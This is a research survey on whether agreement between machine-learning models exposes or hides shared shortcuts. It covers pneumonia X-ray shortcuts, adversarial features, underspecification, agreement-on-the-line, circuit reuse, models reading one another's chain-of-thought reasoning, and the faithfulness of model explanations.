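Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in a separate room, where staff place a metal letter in the corner of each image. Hospital B puts the same letter on every X-ray. Each hospital provides 1,000 test images.

| Images | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, with the letter | 450 | 50 |
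| Hospital A, without the letter | 50 | 450 |
| Hospital B, with the letter | 200 | 800 |

Five classifiers trained at hospital A with different seeds all learn to predict pneumonia whenever they detect the letter. Each is wrong about 10% of images at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. All five make the same prediction for every image, so an error rate estimated from their disagreement would be zero at both hospitals. Their explanations also agree, because every heat map highlights the letter.

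A radiologist who saw one of these heat maps would realise that something was wrong, but only because she knows that a metal letter has nothing to do with pneumonia. She would learn nothing more from the other four.

The example resembles a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the pneumonia-detection network did well on images from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and could make reasonable predictions from how common pneumonia was there.

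Models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays had similar problems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a second source. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the second dataset because it came from a single region, but models trained on it also did well on similar images and badly on images from elsewhere.

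Some shortcuts are much harder to see than a metal letter. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still found clues to where an image came from after the images were cropped to the lungs and many other known differences between sources had been removed. The paper suggests these clues might include the patient's position or the signature of a particular X-ray machine. A heat map that highlighted the lungs would look sensible even if the network was responding to the machine's signature.

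### Fragile features that different networks share

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. The same altered image often fools several networks, even ones with different architectures that were trained on different samples of data.

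Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two definitions. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each input. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most harmful change $\delta$ from a set of permitted small changes $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

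For example, suppose a faint texture has an average $y\,f(x)$ of 0.6, but an invisible change to any image can reduce its $y\,f(x)$ by 1. The average after the worst change to each image is −0.4, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, so that a trained network assigned each one to the wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that class. A picture of a dog, for instance, still looked like a dog but was now labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

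The new networks reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers chose the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy might have come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened. In another version, they gave every class the label of one particular other class, so a network that relied on visible features would have learned to give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the networks must have learned patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct class in ordinary photographs.

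Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images altered with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that different networks use the same fragile features. That idea does not account for all adversarial examples, since other researchers have constructed some that don't transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

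These features are real regularities, unlike the link between "sequel" and negative reviews, so they hold on new photographs of the same kind, and networks trained on separate samples from the same source can all learn them. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't show that a pattern will survive even a tiny change to the input. However, an adversary picks the most harmful change possible, and the changes that come with a new hospital or camera aren't picked to do harm, so the experiment doesn't show how often shared features fail in an ordinary change of domain.

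### Equal test scores, different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks often fail in different ways, which implies that they have not all learned the same shortcuts. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data.

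They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also adapted one pretrained copy of a larger network, BiT, to ImageNet 30 times, with different random choices each time. They then tested all the networks on corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

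| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in scores was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images also did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The probabilities given by two of these networks were about equally reliable for four familiar types of camera, but not for the new one.

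D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a network must use a misleading cue to get the best score on data like its training data. They cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Those marks may carry information that isn't visible in the lesion, in which case every network with the best possible score has to use them, and comparing networks won't expose the problem. But if several rules do equally well, chance in training can decide which one a network learns, and comparing networks can then show that the training data didn't determine the rule.

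The same failure can have both causes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. They measured how closely the networks' associations between gender and occupation followed United States employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. Comparing the networks reveals this variation, but not the association that remains even in the least affected network.

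For pixelated images, the common part is much larger. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard deviation between networks was only 2.4 points. We can also estimate how often the networks made the same mistakes, although the paper does not. On ObjectNet, an average pair of ResNet-50 networks gave the same answer for 49.1% of images. Both could be right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%.

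### What different training data adds

Comparing networks trained on different samples can reveal quirks such as "sequel" that comparing networks trained with different seeds would miss. The table also shows what changing the source can reveal.

| What differs between networks | What their disagreement can reveal | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | Rules that depend on chance in training | Quirks of the training sample and of its source |
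| The training sample, from the same source | Quirks of one sample, such as "sequel" | Regularities of the source, such as hospital A's metal letter |
| The source of the training data | Regularities of one source | Regularities common to all the sources |

Suppose we train five more classifiers at hospital B. Every image there has the letter, so these classifiers can't use it to predict pneumonia and have to learn from the lungs. Suppose also that they all give the same answers, and are right about 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without. They would then predict pneumonia for 320 of the 1,000 test images from hospital B. The classifiers from hospital A predict it for all 1,000, so the two groups disagree about 680 images. One group must be wrong about each of these, so we can tell without any labels that there is a serious problem, but not which group is at fault.

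The COVID-19 studies suggest that both groups could be at fault, since each dataset can have its own shortcuts. Even many sources may share a shortcut. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that networks often rely on grass to recognise cows, and photographs of cows on grass are common everywhere. The best choice of sources therefore depends on which misleading cues researchers want to rule out, and two hospitals that work differently may be more useful than many similar ones.

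### When agreement predicts accuracy in a new domain

Disagreement between networks often gives a good estimate of their error on data similar to their training data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested whether agreement is also informative after a distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data. For most of the shifts, they used at least 150 networks with many different architectures.

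Their method does not treat agreement as an estimate of accuracy. Instead, it measures how agreement changes between familiar and new data, and assumes that accuracy changes in the same way. Let $\text{Agr}$ be the share of inputs for which two networks give the same answer, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches out percentages close to 0 or 100. The method fits a line to many pairs of networks:

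$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

This requires no labels from the new domain. Researchers then put a network's measured accuracy on familiar data into the same formula. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. For a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs, the formula therefore predicts about 81% accuracy in fog. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the networks' real accuracies gives 80%.

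This pattern, called agreement-on-the-line, held for six of the eight shifts in the main comparison. The table shows how well straight lines fitted ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and then the average prediction error in percentage points. The predictions come from a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with others in the new domain.

| Shift | Fit for accuracy | Fit for agreement | Error of the method | Error if agreement is taken as accuracy |
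|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| A newly collected ImageNet test set | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

For cancer tissue and wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. Researchers can check the fit for agreement without labels, so a poor fit can give them a reason not to trust the prediction. But Baek and colleagues observed this connection between the two fits in the shifts they tested, and they do not claim that it is universal. The five pneumonia classifiers would be an exception. If classifiers agree just as often at hospital B as at hospital A, their line predicts no loss of accuracy, and researchers could not tell from the fit that the prediction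 was wrong.

These results come from networks available by 2022, mostly image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method works for more recent large models. One reason for caution is that developers often adapt many models from a single pretrained one, and those models might share more mistakes as a result. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues are consistent with this. By the same calculation as before, an average pair of BiT networks gave the same wrong answer on at least 22.7% of ObjectNet images, or 47% of a network's errors. For the separately trained ResNet-50 networks, the minimum is 31% of errors. This comparison is only a hint, because both figures are minimums and the architectures differ.

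### Are unshared interactions out-of-distribution information?

Researchers usually apply "out-of-distribution" to a whole input, such as an appliance review given to a network trained on film reviews. Chen and colleagues propose applying it to individual interactions, specifically those that networks don't share. An ordinary film review could then contain out-of-distribution information if network B reacts to "they said" and network A does not.

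Their evidence is the comparison of pairs of networks described earlier. The inputs were ordinary examples for each task, so the comparison doesn't show how the unshared interactions behave when the data change.

The proposal is also ambiguous. It could mean that unshared interactions become stronger when the input is unusual, in which case they might serve as a warning, or that they stop predicting the correct label in a new domain. The pneumonia classifiers are a counterexample to both. They all respond to the metal letter, and this shared response is why they fail at hospital B. If one of them had also learned to recognise a shadow on the lung, that unshared pattern would be the only one that still predicted pneumonia correctly there.

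A direct test could go as follows:

1. Train several networks on film reviews and extract each network's interactions separately.
2. Divide the interactions into shared and unshared ones, and match the two groups for order and strength.
3. Using labelled film and appliance reviews, measure how often each interaction pushes the output towards the correct label.
4. Subtract each group's effects from the output and measure how accuracy on appliance reviews changes.

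The proposal would have good support if shared interactions pushed towards the correct label in 85% of film reviews and 80% of appliance reviews, while the figure for unshared ones fell from 85% to 60%. If both figures fell to 70%, sharing would not help predict which interactions stay reliable in the new domain. To test whether unshared interactions can serve as a warning, researchers could measure whether they account for more of the total interaction strength in appliance reviews. The three experiments behind Chen and colleagues' proposal include neither test. Repeating the tests with networks trained on reviews from different websites would show whether sharing is more informative when the sources differ.

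### Does a mechanism from one task recur in another?

Researchers can ask whether a network reuses its internal parts for new tasks. Universality is the separate claim that two networks have the same parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) investigated both in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

Merullo and colleagues began with a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT2-Small, a language model. It completes sentences such as "Robert gave a ring to" after a sentence that mentions Matthew and Robert. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads then reduce attention to this name, and mover heads copy the remaining one, "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the larger GPT2-Medium, with small differences. One head that lowers the probability of names responded only to the repeated name in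 GPT2-Medium, whereas its counterparts in GPT2-Small responded to all names.

To look for recurrence across tasks, the researchers gave GPT2-Medium a description of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with the output for a different question, and measured how much this changed the answer. Again, some heads detected a repeated word, here the object's name, and mover heads copied the answer. Instead of inhibition heads, the model used "content gatherer" heads, which passed on information about which object the question referred to. When the researchers blocked this information, the model's accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three colours.

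The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of them. Two random selections of the same sizes from GPT2-Medium's 384 heads would share about two (this calculation is not in the paper). However, Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit for comparing numbers in GPT2-Small has essentially nothing in common with the one for names.

Although the two tasks share 78% of the heads, the model preferred the correct name every time but gave the right colour in only 49.6% of cases. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Adjusting four heads to make the circuit work more as it does for names raised accuracy to 93.7%. The existing parts could therefore do the new task when they received the right signals, but the model did not produce those signals by itself. So finding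 a familiar circuit in a new task is a poor guide to performance, although it can help researchers work out why the model fails.

Later studies also find partial reuse. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues (2024) found that a model reused the circuit for names when they varied the prompts, but with additional connections. The 2026 paper selected attention heads using a symbolic version of a task and found that they also had an effect in an ordinary-language version. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so, as the paper acknowledges, they may share only the way the model produces that answer. The paper also describes a study by de Varda and colleagues (2026) that tests generalisation more directly than counting shared heads does, by examining whether the overlap between circuits predicts a model's accuracy when arithmetic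 problems change from numerals to words.

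## Can one language model's written reasoning guide other models?

Researchers can put one model's chain of thought in another model's prompt and see what the second model answers. The chain of thought is already text, so they don't have to extract it from the first network, as they would an interaction or a circuit. Pal and colleagues used this method with five reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and the two largest had 32 billion.

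The study used 100 problems from each of two collections. A MedCalc-Bench problem gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value, such as body mass index. In Instruction Induction, the model is given five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the instruction that turns each input into its output, such as "Find the smallest even number in the list and give its square root."

### Four sources of reasoning

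A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers and then gives its answer. Pal and colleagues controlled what stood between the markers:

- **Empty:** no text at all.
- **Default:** the model's own reasoning, produced either by always choosing the most probable next token or by random sampling.
- **Transfer:** another model's default reasoning.
- **Ensemble:** reasoning that several models wrote together.

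To write an ensemble text, two models act as generators and a third as evaluator:

1. The generators read the problem and the reasoning so far, and produce three candidates for the next sentence, each up to 15 tokens long.
2. The evaluator calculates each candidate's perplexity, $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i\big)$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the $i$-th of the $m$ tokens.
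3. The candidate with the lowest perplexity joins the text.
4. The process repeats until a generator ends the reasoning or the text reaches its maximum length.

The perplexity is 2 if the evaluator gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. The evaluator therefore chooses the most predictable sentence, and the procedure doesn't check whether that sentence is true.

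A model could agree with a text's author simply by copying the answer. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, delete the sentences that stated an answer. They then used two measures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = I\big(l_{\text{eval}}(x \mid z),\, a\big), \qquad \text{Consistency} = \sum_{l \in L} I\big(l_{\text{eval}}(x \mid z),\, l(x \mid z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z$ the shared text, $a$ the right answer and $L$ the group of models. $l_{\text{eval}}(x \mid z)$ is the tested model's answer to $x$ after reading $z$. For MedCalc-Bench, $I$ is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. For Instruction Induction, $I$ is BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The reported consistency is an average over pairs of models.

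Suppose five models read the same text and answer 25, 25, 25, 31 and 31. Four of the ten pairs of answers match, so consistency is 0.4. Accuracy is 0.6 if the right answer is 25 and 0 if it is 28, but consistency is 0.4 in both cases.

### More agreement, but not always better answers

With shared reasoning, consistency between models rose from 25% to 66% on MedCalc-Bench and from 54% to 62% on Instruction Induction. When a single model answered the same MedCalc-Bench problem with each of the two default methods, its answers matched 20% to 50% of the time. Different models that read the same reasoning could therefore agree more often than one model agreed with itself after reasoning twice.

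Whether the shared text improved the answers depended on who wrote it. The table shows accuracy on MedCalc-Bench after o4-mini had removed the answers.

| Source of the reasoning | Average of the five models | Nemotron-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 10% | 45% |
| The model itself (most probable tokens) | 32% | 14% | 43% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 23% | 14% | 24% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 24% | 21% | 26% |
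| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 26% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 34% | 39% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| Ensemble of QwQ and DAPO, with GPT-OSS as evaluator | 40% | 39% | 41% |

Reasoning from the two weakest models lowered average accuracy below what the models achieved with no reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B did worst with Nemotron's text, which cut its accuracy from 45% to 24%. With only 100 problems, the small differences between the stronger sources may be due to chance.

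The models also converged on the same wrong answers. Average accuracy never exceeded 41% with any text, even with the answers left in, so both models could have been right in at most 41% of comparisons. When consistency was 66%, they must therefore have given the same wrong answer in at least 25% of comparisons. This calculation is not in the paper.

Pal and colleagues then trained two more models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They gave the original five models the reasoning that each of these two produced before and after training.

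| Author of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Readers' average accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

After training, DeepSeek's text led the models that read it to agree much more often, but it did not make them more accurate. With Llama's text, both agreement and accuracy rose. Two models are too few to tell which outcome is typical, but the DeepSeek result shows that agreement can increase without accuracy improving.

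In a small user study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four configurations: the default reasoning of GPT-OSS and DAPO, and two ensembles. Configurations with higher consistency got higher ratings, and consistency tracked the ratings more closely than accuracy did. Pal and colleagues urge caution because there were only four configurations. Many participants also lacked the medical knowledge to use the reasoning, so they were asked to judge how clear it was instead. The study therefore suggests that people prefer reasoning that models follow consistently, but it does not show whether such reasoning helps people find the right answer.

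### Why a text works on other models

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what models take from another model's written reasoning. Three stronger models wrote the reasoning and four weaker ones read it. The researchers divided each text into ten parts and showed the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. Depending on the condition, the readers either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

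On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, readers who had to answer immediately usually copied the answer from the text. In 94.5% of cases, they first gave the right answer only when the text had already stated it. When readers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first right answers came before the text stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, 64% of first right answers came before the text stated the answer even when readers had to answer immediately, partly because they could answer some questions without help.

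Agreement between reader models was a poor sign that they were right. When the researchers cut off an AIME text as soon as two readers gave the same immediate answer, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than the accuracy of the model that wrote it. Waiting until four readers agreed at two successive points closed this gap, but by then the text had usually stated the answer.

Cheng and colleagues left the answers in, so their results do not show that the readers in the earlier study were copying. But deleting answers may not be enough to prevent copying. Suppose a text states that a patient weighs 81 kg, that her height squared is 3.24 m², and that body mass index is weight divided by height squared. The text doesn't contain the answer, but the reader only has to do one division to get it. Deleting sentences from GPT-OSS's text also lowered Nemotron's accuracy in the MedCalc-Bench experiment,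 from 39% to 26%.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests whether a weaker model can reach the right answer from another model's reasoning. One of its scores penalises reasoning that reveals the answer in the first step.

### Following a text is not the same as working alike

Models that read the same written reasoning may agree only because researchers gave them the same text, and they might have approached the problem differently alone. A pattern found inside two separately trained networks is a different kind of evidence. If both networks treat "not good" as a unit, each learned to do so in its own training run, so the match is evidence about what both learned.

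The text does not have to describe how the model that wrote it reached its answer, either. Suppose a model recalls the answer to a problem from its training data and then writes out a textbook derivation. Other models can follow the derivation to the same answer, so consistency is perfect, even though the first model did not use the derivation to find the answer. To test whether an explanation describes the model that wrote it, researchers have to compare the explanation with what that model does in other cases.

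### Do a model's own explanations predict it better?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models. They turned records from seven datasets into 7,000 pairs of similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. A reference model answered one question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the other question, first without the explanation and then with it. In most datasets, the second question used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

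Their score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 72% to 81%, NSG is $0.09/0.28$, or about 32%. Each of the 18 models' explanations improved the predictors' accuracy on average, with NSG scores from 11% to 37%.

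Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the reference model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
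| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's combined several reasons, including her low salary and junior position. When the researchers increased her education and her time at the company, the two models gave different answers. Both explanations had justified the original answer equally well, but all five predictors got the reference model's new answer right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

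Such cases are the exception. The other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the reference model's own. Since the predictors were right about 72% of the time without any explanation, even the largest difference, 4.3 points of NSG, is only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy (neither this figure nor the 88% to 95% range is in the paper). Most of the useful information was therefore common to models that gave the same answer, but a small, consistent part was specific to one model.

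Some of the benefit shared by explanations from different models may have little to do with the reasons they give. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the reference model's answer stayed the same, but in 18% when it had the explanation. Another model's explanation of the same answer could also correct this bias.

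Explanations can also mislead every predictor. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, which killed four men and saved four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Other models given this principle would probably also have chosen not to swerve in the original dilemma, so the explanation could score well for consistency between readers even though it described GPT-5.2 poorly.

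Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar division between shared and specific information. They used three smaller models and 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought improved predictions of its own next answer by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Hong and Roth don't report limiting this comparison to cases where the models had given the same first answer, so some of the gap may come from chains of thought that argued for an answer the other model had not given.

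### Where the advantage comes from

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines privileged access as a model's ability to use information about its own internal computation that others could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

Their experiment does not establish this, because the other models were at a disadvantage. Each explained its own answer and had no chance to learn how the reference model usually behaves. GPT-5.2 may tend to give weight to time at a company, both when it explains an answer and when it answers the next question. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour even if it never inspected its own computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the related possibility that models in earlier experiments succeeded by working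 out what they would answer and then describing the result.

A stricter test gives an outside model the same evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so neither showed any sign of privileged access to its own behaviour.

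Other results are mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour, and a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. But in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model trained to explain its own behaviour explained it better than another model trained to explain that same behaviour.

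These studies do not refute the finding that a model's own explanations are slightly more informative than another model's. Karvonen and colleagues tested two small models on yes-or-no predictions, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations from a wider range of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A combined design could let an outside model study several hundred of the reference model's answers before explaining a new one. If the outside model's explanations were then as useful for predicting the reference model's answers as the reference model's own, the advantage would come from knowing how the reference model tends to answer, which others could learn from enough examples.
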